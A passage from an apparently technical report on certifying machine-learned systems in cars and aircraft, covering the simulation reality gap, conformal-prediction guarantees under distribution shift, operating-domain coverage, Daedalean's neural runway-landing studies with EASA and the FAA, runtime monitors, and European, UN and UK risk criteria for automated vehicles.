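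In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving that require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). An amendment submitted with the text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Simulator credibility assessment therefore belongs to the second of the four grades of acceptance, methods written into rules.

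### A small car in simulation and in reality

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured how far closed-loop results in a simulator differ from real ones. They built a virtual copy of a small indoor car and its tracks. They tested a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular system that used a depth sensor to find obstacles and separate software to plan a path around them.

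The researchers tested each system in full simulation, on a real car receiving simulated sensor data, in mixed reality, and entirely in the real world. In mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, but software inserted virtual objects into their data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
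| Camera network, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
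| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator predicted that the camera network would fail on a bend that the real car handled every time, and that it would succeed in a room where the real car always failed. A certifier who saw only the easy test would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the obstacles' true positions. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. In left turns, its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed that error but not the camera network's false failures. A simulator could therefore pass an autoland-style check of the vehicle's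 movements and still produce wrong results for a camera-based controller.

The samples are small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would still occur about once in 13 comparisons. The camera network's result on the bend is much harder to attribute to chance, because under the same assumption a split that uneven would occur only about once in 126 comparisons. Tests of a small car in two rooms also can't show how large the gap is for full-size vehicles. But a difference in failure rates is a lower bound on d, so d was probably large for that bend, and adding it to ε would leave no useful guarantee.

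Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported more than one kind of measure of the gap between simulation and real operation, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. If a study reports only that simulated images have become more realistic, it doesn't establish that the simulator's test results have become more reliable.

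### Guarantees that allow for a shift

A small shift in conditions lowers statistical coverage by at most d, so *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) overstates the effect of such shifts when it says that the guarantees of planners based on conformal prediction "collapse" when conditions change. Engineers can allow for this loss in advance with robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the claimed set. If they want 90% coverage and know that d is at most 5%, they calibrate for 95%. With 99 runs, the cut-off then moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. If d could be 10% or more, this method gives no finite cut-off.

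It is difficult to know d. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) presents a method for predicting during operation whether a system will violate its requirements. The method assumes a known limit on the f-divergence between test and service trajectories. The f-divergences, which include total variation, measure how much two distributions differ. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) relies on the same kind of limit and triggers a safety override if any trajectory in the enlarged set would violate the requirement. Test data alone can't supply the limit, because they contain no information about service.

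Other methods replace this assumption with a different one:

- *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC* divides the inputs into regions and assumes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a quantity can change as the input changes. Together with the size of a region, this limits the effect of a shift within it. The assumption is easier to defend for positions and speeds than for images.
- Rahaman and colleagues use a generative model to produce data for the new environment, then apply robust conformal prediction to allow for the model's own errors. They still need a limit on those errors, and they tested the method only in a simulator.
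- Weighted conformal prediction, an older method, gives more weight to test runs that resemble service. Engineers have to know how much more common each situation is in service, and the system must behave the same way in a given situation as it did in the tests.
- Adaptive conformal inference, from 2021, adjusts the claimed set after each error or success and needs no limit on the shift. But it controls the error rate only over a long run, which is little comfort if the first error is a crash.

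### Coverage of operating conditions

Engineers can also try to test every part of the operating domain, usually called the operational design domain (ODD), however rare. In its guidance, EASA asks for test data that cover the whole domain but doesn't specify how to demonstrate that coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing the domain into bins and requiring at least one test in every relevant bin.

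They tried this on VerticalCAS, the open-source collision avoidance system that gives vertical advice. Dividing up its five variables produced 55,296,000 bins:

100 altitude differences × 32 own vertical speeds × 32 intruder vertical speeds × 60 times to closest approach × 9 previous advisories

The researchers reduced the number of bins to 192,000 by keeping the intruder in level flight and ignoring the previous advisory. They then removed bins in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or were too far apart to collide in time, which left 76,416. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these bins, or 2.62%. They had not designed the earlier simulations to cover the domain, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

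This percentage is very different from statistical coverage. If the 1.97 million rows had been independent clean runs, they would have bounded the violation probability at about 1.5 in a million with 95% confidence, even with more than 97% of the bins empty. One clean run in every bin would cover all the operating conditions, but at the same confidence level it would bound the violation probability within each bin at only 95%. Lowering that bound to 1%, with 95% confidence for each bin separately, would take 299 clean runs per bin, or about 23 million in total. Stefani and colleagues call coverage of operating conditions "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

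The choice of which bins to exclude also depends on assumptions about how fast each aircraft can climb or descend. With ten seconds left, the researchers exclude altitude differences above about 630 feet, because the pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. If the intruder could also change altitude at that rate, the limit would be about 1,170 feet. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation has to change for a manoeuvring intruder.

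Excluding states where the aircraft are moving apart from the tests is harder to justify in a closed loop. If the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, it is safe for now, but a faulty network could tell the pilot to climb, and the tests would never check for that. Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, but a bin counts as covered after a single test, which runs only one of those networks.

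The domain may be incomplete if experts write it from memory. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) constructs it from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded point makes nearby conditions count as part of the domain, and a threshold sets the boundary. A condition that occurred 1,000 times affects the boundary no more than one that occurred once, so the resulting score is not a probability. The method could help engineers recognise service runs outside the domain, but they would still have to count those runs to estimate d.

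### What a proof would change

Engineers who demand proof argue for abandoning failure rates. They object that nobody can establish d or ρ for an open environment, so a probability that depends on them is a guess. A proof holds for every state within its limits, however often each state occurs.

When a proof's assumptions hold, ε is zero, so the bound ρε is also zero for any finite ρ. The other bound, ε + d, becomes d, where d now stands for the chance that a run breaks those assumptions. If that chance is 1%, the proof alone can't support a violation probability below 1%.

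If perception errors were independent, about 27% of 100-picture runs would contain at least one error outside the 99.68% limits used for the taxiing aircraft. Most such errors might be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them. Errors with a common cause would affect fewer runs but come in clusters, which are more likely to push the aircraft off the runway. To find out how often this happens, the engineers would need the same records of real operation they need for a statistical claim.

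## Neural networks in aircraft: the Daedalean studies and the rules that followed

Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016 to develop software for autonomous flight, has collected some records of this kind for camera-based networks and analysed them with aviation regulators. Its first study with EASA ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. EASA called the report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), a first major step towards defining learning assurance, but noted that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case.

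A second study with EASA, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a system for detecting other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 2024 edition is a reissue, to which EASA (2024) added an appendix on graphics processors that the first edition had left out for confidentiality.

From September 2020 to September 2021, the FAA and Daedalean returned to landing guidance and tested it in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes the study in enough detail for a reader to check the statistical argument.

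### From a picture to a position

The landing system gives the pilot of a light aircraft the same kind of guidance as a radio beam, using a forward-looking camera and a database of runways. It works in these steps:

1. The camera takes a 12-megapixel picture six times a second.
2. A neural network finds the runways in the picture, and a tracker, which is ordinary software, follows them from one picture to the next.
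3. Once the pilot or flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the coordinates of the point where its two sides would meet.
4. Geometry turns the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. A narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one further away, so this step needs the runway's true width from the database.
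5. A Kalman filter smooths the result by weighing each new estimate against a prediction based on how the aircraft has been moving.

The second network consists of four networks that Daedalean trained from different random starting points. The system averages their answers and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the four fail in different ways, an assumption that a complete assessment would have to justify.

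The operating domain is narrow. The system needs daylight, a marked hard runway, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. It gives guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway (about 3.7 kilometres to 560 metres), so a pilot or another system has to complete the landing.

### The W-shaped process

Aviation developers usually draw their work as a V. They go down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other side through tests at each level. EASA and Daedalean added a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W. The added stages are:

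- Data management: collect and label images for training, validation and testing that match the requirements.
- Learning process management: choose the performance measures, the candidate models and the training software before training begins.
- Model training: train and compare models on the training and validation images until one is best.
- Learning process verification: run the chosen model on the test images, work out how well it should perform on new ones, and study its failures.
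- Model implementation: convert the model for the aircraft's computer, for example by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely.
- Inference model verification: check that the converted model still performs as well and runs fast enough.
- Independent data and learning verification: confirm that the developers kept the test images out of training and that the data match the requirements.

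Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the test images can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully. The same problem arises when the runs meant to check a safe set are also used to choose it. The conversion stage matters because a statistical result applies to the model that produced it, and removing some of a network's connections creates a different model.

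Conventional software assurance does not produce a failure rate. The W-shaped process, however, requires developers to estimate the network's performance on unseen data and pass that estimate to the engineers who assess the whole system. It therefore combines elements of the process and statistical views, and the assurance it provides can be no stronger than the estimate.

### A bound on an average

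The estimate rests on an inequality that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_out ≤ E_in + ε_gen

E_out is the network's average error over all the images it will process in operation, and E_in is its average error on the test images. The generalization term, ε_gen, allows for the difference between them. Daedalean's δ, written β in earlier sections, is the chance of an unlucky test sample.

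The theoretical bounds that Kaindl and Kramer hoped to use were still weak for large networks in 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues cite an image classifier that was right on 65% of validation images, while the theory guaranteed an accuracy of only a little over 5%. They therefore used an approach that relies on a large number of test images and does not depend on how the network works.

They first divided each error by the uncertainty that the network itself had predicted, so an error of 1 is one predicted standard deviation. If these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then for n independent images

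ε_gen = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, converts a probability into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. For the landing network, the researchers assumed that σ was below 5, which is well above what they had measured, and used a million images. They wanted limits on the average and the spread of all six outputs to hold together with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷, so they divided 10⁻⁷ by 12. The result is

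ε_gen ≈ 5.76 × 5 / √1,000,000 ≈ 0.029

For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's sides meet, the signed errors had a measured average of 0.284, so the bound puts the true average between 0.255 and 0.313. Errors to the left and right cancel in this average, so the separate limit on the spread is just as important. That limit puts the standard deviation for the same output between 0.37 and 0.74.

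The million test images were hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues took their averages from the validation images and assumed that a million test images would give the same averages, an assumption they described as optimistic. Collecting the real images would take about 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. An aviation project could afford that, so the number of images is not the main obstacle.

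Independence is harder to achieve. The researchers found that the network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. A million pictures therefore contain about as much information as 55,000 independent ones, and ε_gen rises from 0.029 to about 0.12.

Some errors last much longer than three seconds because they are specific to a runway. The errors for one runway in the validation data were consistently in one direction, probably because the network had seen too few similar runways in training. The researchers left this runway out of the calculation because it would have added a vertical offset to the guidance. Their guarantee therefore excludes that runway, where a pilot would get the same wrong guidance on every approach.

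For errors of this kind, the sample size is the number of runways tested. If a developer tested on 100 randomly chosen runways and found no bad ones, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that at most 3% of runways are bad, at 95% confidence, no matter how many pictures the aircraft had taken of each.

Even with perfect sampling, the inequality would bound only the average error. A network that is wrong by 1 metre in 999 pictures and by 100 metres in the next has an average error of about 1.1 metres. Even if the standard deviation is also known, an error ten standard deviations from the average can occur up to 1% of the time when the distribution could have any shape. For a normal distribution, the probability is about 10⁻²³. A failure rate calculated by assuming a normal distribution has the same weakness as RoMA's fitted curves, and the network's errors departed from the normal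 curve mainly at the extremes.

Balduzzi and colleagues also checked how much of the operating domain their data covered. They divided three position variables into ten intervals each and had images for about 700 of the 1,000 possible combinations. The missing combinations were mostly dangerous approaches that pilots avoid, such as steep ones from far to one side. The images also included too little bad weather, no desert surroundings and no runways wider than 50 metres. They concluded that the data were not complete enough. They left for a production-level analysis the stricter check of whether conditions appeared in the same proportions as in service.

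### From one picture to a failure of the system

A single bad picture rarely matters, because the tracker and the filter combine many. Suppose the first network misses the runway in 10% of pictures, and the tracker gives up only after a set number of misses in a row. A five-minute track contains 1,800 pictures. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the chance of losing the runway at least once:

| Misses in a row before the tracker gives up | Chance of losing the runway in five minutes |
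|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | About 1 in 6 million |

An engineer can run this calculation backwards to turn a safety target into a requirement for the network. With a limit of ten misses, even an ordinary network that misses the runway in 6% of pictures would lose it during a five-minute track with a probability of only about 10⁻⁹, which would seem to meet an extremely demanding target.

The calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the last. Ten pictures take less than two seconds, and the second network's errors persisted for about three. The researchers did not report how long the first network's misses last. If they also came in blocks of 18 pictures, with a 10% chance of missing each block, a five-minute track would contain 100 blocks, and the chance of losing the runway would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Real misses probably fall between these extremes, and choosing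 the right number of misses for the tracker requires measuring how they cluster. Balduzzi and colleagues present the calculation that assumes independence as an illustration and say a complete assessment would include correlations.

Their formula for false detections has the same limitation. If false detections appear at random places in the picture, several in a row will almost never line up well enough for the tracker to follow them. But in the flight tests, the false detections came from real objects that looked like runways and, like runways, stayed in the same place from picture to picture. Between airports, for example, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which resembled a runway and its two ends.

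The researchers tested the position estimate by simulating one straight and one curved approach. They calculated the right answer for each moment, added random network errors with the spread found earlier, and ran a Kalman filter on the result. Over 20 runs of each approach, the unfiltered estimates were noisy, with very high errors in altitude and sideways position on the curved approach. The filter removed the large outliers. However, the simulated errors were independent from one picture to the next, and a filter handles such errors best because they tend to cancel. An error that persists for several seconds is harder to distinguish from real movement.

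The simulated aircraft also followed its planned path whatever the filter reported. These runs therefore measure the error in the guidance, not where the aircraft would go if an autopilot followed it. A reachability claim would need the autopilot and the aircraft's response in the loop.

The researchers classed wrong guidance without a warning as major when a pilot can see the runway, and assigned the guidance function to Level C. In an aircraft with no pilot, they classed the same failure as catastrophic, which calls for Level A. They drew fault trees for two failures but gave no probabilities for the causes, so the study gives no failure rate per flight hour for either use.

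### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing made two flights from Orlando Melbourne airport. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the aircraft, and the system displayed its guidance on a tablet. FAA staff observed. The campaign had 18 test approaches, plus the landing at the end of each flight:

| Runway | Earlier approaches used in training | Test | Result |
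|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 in clear daylight | Good guidance, but sharp turns briefly lost the runway |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 in clear daylight | Good in two, no guidance in two |
| Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | Landing in daylight, 8-degree descent | Good |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3, with severe glare in the first few approaches of the flight | Good, with a small error in distance and height |
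| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 in fading light | Engaged at 1.4 nautical miles at first, then closer in, but always beyond 1 |
| Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | Landing in low light | Did not engage |

On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. GPS was the best reference available, but it had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so some of the difference may have come from errors in the GPS.

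At Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the right one. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. In sharp turns, the system lost sight of the runway because the prototype's computer could run the first network only every 1.4 seconds.

The error in distance and height came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. Balduzzi and colleagues counted this as wrong guidance without a warning, which they class as major with a pilot and catastrophic without one. Better training of the networks would not have prevented the error.

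The tests helped find faults like these but provide little evidence about failure rates. Even 18 approaches without any problem would only bound the failure probability below about 15%, at 95% confidence. All seven approaches to unfamiliar runways were at one airport, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar airports in general.

Daedalean concluded that the system performed well and that the causes of its failures were well understood. FAA pilots observed that in the evening the system did not detect a runway they could see themselves. Both can be true, because the last landing was well outside the approved light conditions and the camera's fixed settings made its pictures darker than the pilots' view. But the light does not change abruptly when the sun reaches 5 degrees, and a pilot who relies on the system has to know where its limits are.

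The FAA did not conclude that the system was safe enough to certify. The project aimed partly to inform certification policy, but a notice in the report states that the report is not FAA policy and that its findings do not necessarily represent the agency's views. The FAA released the report on 23 May 2022, according to a company statement published by AVweb (2022).

### What a monitor can and cannot replace

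The performance guarantee doesn't apply to out-of-distribution inputs, so Daedalean designed a monitor that uses several checks to reject them. One compares the aircraft's rough position, from satellites or motion sensors, with the operating domain. Another measures image quality, and a third uses the four networks' uncertainty estimates.

The researchers tested the third check on real runway pictures and on pictures in which the first network had wrongly detected a runway. They reported 96.4% recall and 98.6% precision at the chosen threshold. Recall rose as they loosened the threshold, so these figures appear to describe the pictures the check accepted. On that reading, it rejected about 3.6% of the real runways, and about 1.4% of the pictures it accepted contained no runway. The rejected runways were hard to see, very far away or very close. The check was not ready in time for the Florida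 flights, so those flights provide no evidence about how it works in the air.

Cima and colleagues treat monitoring as a complement to guarantees on the network. An out-of-distribution monitor establishes that a picture looks familiar, which is a condition for the guarantees to apply. The network can still be wrong about a familiar picture, so even a good monitor cannot support the safety argument alone.

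A monitor that checks the network's output needs some information about the correct answer. Satellite navigation is a much better source for this than the network's own camera, because its errors have different causes, while a monitor using the same camera may make the same mistakes as the network. But Daedalean and the FAA were interested in the landing system partly as a backup for when satellite signals are jammed, falsified or lost, and at those times the check would be unavailable or misleading.

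The arithmetic also requires a figure for the network:

rate of undetected errors = rate of network errors × share that the monitor misses

Suppose a network gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses 1% of these errors. Undetected errors then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is the FAA's limit for major failures on large aeroplanes. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures, the monitor could miss at most one error in a million. By the zero-failure rule, showing this would require testing the monitor on about three million dangerous errors without a miss. Calculating the rate of undetected errors also requires knowing the network's error rate.

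The case for monitors is still strong. In the first example, the monitor allows the network to be 100 times less reliable, and developers can test for an error rate of one in 1,000 hours. At Vero Beach, the system's own uncertainty estimate stopped it from giving guidance for the wrong runway. Withholding guidance does little harm there, because the pilot can land by eye. An aircraft without a pilot would have to land another way or go around, and would do so often if the monitor rejected many good pictures.

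No check on the picture would have caught the wrong runway width, because the picture was normal and the network read it correctly. The system then combined the network's output with the wrong width. A monitor for that fault would have to compare the final position estimate with an independent measurement.

### From joint studies to proposed rules

The Daedalean work belongs to the third grade of acceptance, a joint study with a regulator. The second EASA report carries a disclaimer that it does not create "any expectations with respect to any future certification or approval whatsoever". EASA still used findings from both studies in drafting its first guidance on machine learning, which it opened for comment in April 2021.

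That guidance covered Level 1, in which AI assists a person. A second issue in March 2024 added Level 2, in which a person and an AI work together and the AI can act under human oversight. The landing system would be Level 1 when it advises a pilot, and Level 2 or 3 when it steers through an autopilot.

EASA moved from guidance towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

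On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, in which the human user may be at a distance or absent, and covers reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. Many learned controllers are trained this way, whereas Daedalean trained its networks on labelled pictures, which let a developer measure the error on each picture. In reinforcement learning there is often no single right answer at each step, so the developer has to judge whole runs, which are also what a reachability claim covers.

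In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said it expects applicants to show that their data represent the operating domain, that the model generalises and is robust, and that this evidence connects to the aircraft's safety assessment. It also expects them to detect changes in data and performance after deployment. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system, and it cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

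These are mostly objectives, and an applicant still has to find a method that meets them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Without such guidelines, two applicants could report very different generalization bounds for the same network because one treated every picture as independent and the other treated every runway as independent.

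Industry standards usually fill such gaps, as DO-178C does for conventional software. In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, published a statement of concerns about existing standards. The committee had more than 500 members by then. Its planned process standard for machine learning is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A standard becomes much more useful to an applicant once a regulator recognises it as a way to comply, which would put it in the second grade of acceptance.

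The FAA has published less guidance that an applicant could use. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans, and distinguishes systems that developers train once from systems that keep learning in service. The agency was still sponsoring exploratory studies in July 2026, when it published Paul and colleagues' study of a hypothetical runway system.

### The traffic detector and the missing precedent

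Daedalean's traffic detector, PilotEye, has come closer to approval than its landing system. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) described PilotEye as the company's first product to go through certification, with the FAA and EASA examining it at the same time. It is unclear whether either agency has since approved it, how severe they consider its failures, or what evidence they would accept.

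PilotEye is easier to justify to a certifier than a network that steers, because it adds to existing traffic-avoidance systems by looking for aircraft they can't detect, such as a glider without a transmitter. If it misses the glider, the risk is roughly what it would have been without PilotEye, unless the pilot has started looking out of the window less. A certifier could compare encounters with and without the system, as engineers did for TCAS. Approval on those grounds would set a precedent for neural networks in aircraft, but it would not show that a certifier had accepted a probability of staying out of unsafe states.

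Destinus has bought Daedalean for CHF 180 million, or about $225 million, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2025). Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026) also reported the sale. Destinus plans to continue Daedalean's civil work and use its technology for interceptors and for navigation without satellite signals. Military aircraft fall outside EASA's civil certification, so success in military use would not show whether a civil regulator accepts the evidence.

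No publicly documented approval of a neural network in an aircraft rests on a sampled reachability certificate. Daedalean's studies contain several parts of such a certificate, including sampled errors, a model of the filter and a list of operating conditions, but their simulations leave out the aircraft's response. In an interview with Vertical, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur described a later 70-nautical-mile helicopter flight without satellite signals, in which vision-based navigation fed a flight management system linked to the autopilot. One flight shows that the closed loop can work, but a certificate would need many such flights or a simulator whose images a regulator trusts.

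## Automated vehicles: risk targets, driving records and what regulators approved

Driverless cars have a long record of commercial operation with nobody at the controls, which regulators lack for neural networks in aircraft. European law includes a suggested number for judging such a record, but only in a footnote.

### Broken parts, design faults and performance limits

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, limits failure rates only for random hardware faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could regain control. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. At level D, which often applies to steering and braking, random hardware faults must cause the hazard fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Engineers calculate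 this rate from the failure rates of individual components.

Design faults have no such rate. For these, ISO 26262 prescribes how developers specify, write, review and test the software, with more rigour at higher levels, much as DO-178C does in aviation.

A camera network that overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing doesn't fit well into either category. ISO 21448 (2022) covers performance limits like this one. Developers have to reduce the hazardous situations they know about and show, through road tests and simulation, that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough. They can use statistics for this, by choosing an acceptance criterion and deriving a validation target from it:

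criterion = rate of dangerous behaviour × P(someone is exposed) × P(nobody prevents the crash) × P(serious injury)

Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the developer accepts 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour from this false braking. Another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the resulting crashes cause a serious injury. The car may then brake falsely 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴ times per hour. By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 hours without false braking would show that the car meets this limit at 95% confidence, and 50 test cars could complete them in 600 hours each. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours. Because the three probabilities shorten the test by a factor of 10,000, a certifier should examine them as closely as the test itself. If the car will drive in city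 traffic where someone follows closely half the time, the test has to be five times as long.

UL 4600, a US standard, lists what the safety case for an autonomous product must address but does not set a maximum acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on errors that trained models and their data cause in vehicles.

### Europe's 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. According to a footnote, a criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" when such vehicles first go on the market. The European Commission based the figure on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks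 and cars in the EU.

The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service, so the test is close to GAMAB, the French railway rule. The regulation is in force, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the footnote unchanged when it added rules for cars that park themselves.

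A manufacturer can't confirm the indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour from road experience before approval, because doing so at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours a year, they would need almost seven years to reach 30 million hours. At exactly the indicative rate, they would cause a death about every two years.

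In 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published guidance on how manufacturers could argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It describes three methods that approval authorities would accept:

- Simulate the known scenarios with sampled parameters and statistical models of the system's weaknesses, such as sensor noise, then weight each scenario by how often it occurs.
- Run a particular software version through complete logs of earlier trips, and estimate how many collisions it would have had and how severe they would have been.
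- Test on real roads, but split the criterion into smaller ones for separate weaknesses that would have to coincide to cause a dangerous failure.

The simulation method closely resembles the average-risk calculation for automatic landing. Its result could be a probabilistic reachability claim if the software version is fixed, the set of scenarios is defined and collisions are counted. The JRC warns that the result is valid only if the scenarios and the models of weaknesses are accurate and complete enough, and that data on the most severe crashes are scarce.

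Replaying logs lets a developer reassess each software release without driving all the miles again. But the other drivers in the log can't react to what the new software does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated vehicle, so the developer needs a model of how that driver would have responded.

Splitting the criterion between sensors can reduce testing even further. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. About 30,000 encounters would be enough to test each sensor against its limit of one miss in 10,000. As with multiple versions of a program, though, the errors may not be independent, since heavy rain might affect both sensors.

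The guidance is voluntary, and the JRC recommends combining these numbers with qualitative arguments. The JRC also notes that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from overall accident data and doesn't reflect competent, careful driving or the state of the art, although under the regulation manufacturers should consider both where data exist.

### Competent and careful drivers

The newest international rules use a human driver as the benchmark instead of setting a numerical risk target. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation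 and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both apply to systems that let the driver stop watching the road and to fully driverless ones. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The rules rely mainly on three kinds of evidence: a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring and reporting in service. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules contrasted this approach with strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise found no single performance metric in the draft. A manufacturer may therefore include a statistical result in its safety case, but no particular result guarantees approval.

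The accompanying guidance will determine much of what this means in practice. One proposed amendment, described in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, without presuming that any one approach is better. Another, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), deals with how many tests are "sufficient" to check what the system does when it can't continue driving. The Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and instead asked manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios. This change concerns one paragraph of the rules, but it makes that evidence harder to compare between manufacturers. The guidance was still a draft, due to go to a UN working party in September 2026.

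British law uses almost the same phrase. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety equivalent to, or better than, that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, sets out draft principles for deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. There are ten, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. They draw on five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, responding to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The most important evidence would therefore be how the vehicle drives, and an applicant with a low casualty rate would still have to explain why its vehicle regularly ignored traffic signs. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* notes that the government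 may also use the principles to monitor vehicles after authorisation.

Careful driving is a harder standard to meet than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In the United States, about 30% of road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. Careful driving is also harder to measure, because police record crashes but nobody records how many miles careful people drive without one.

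### 275 million miles

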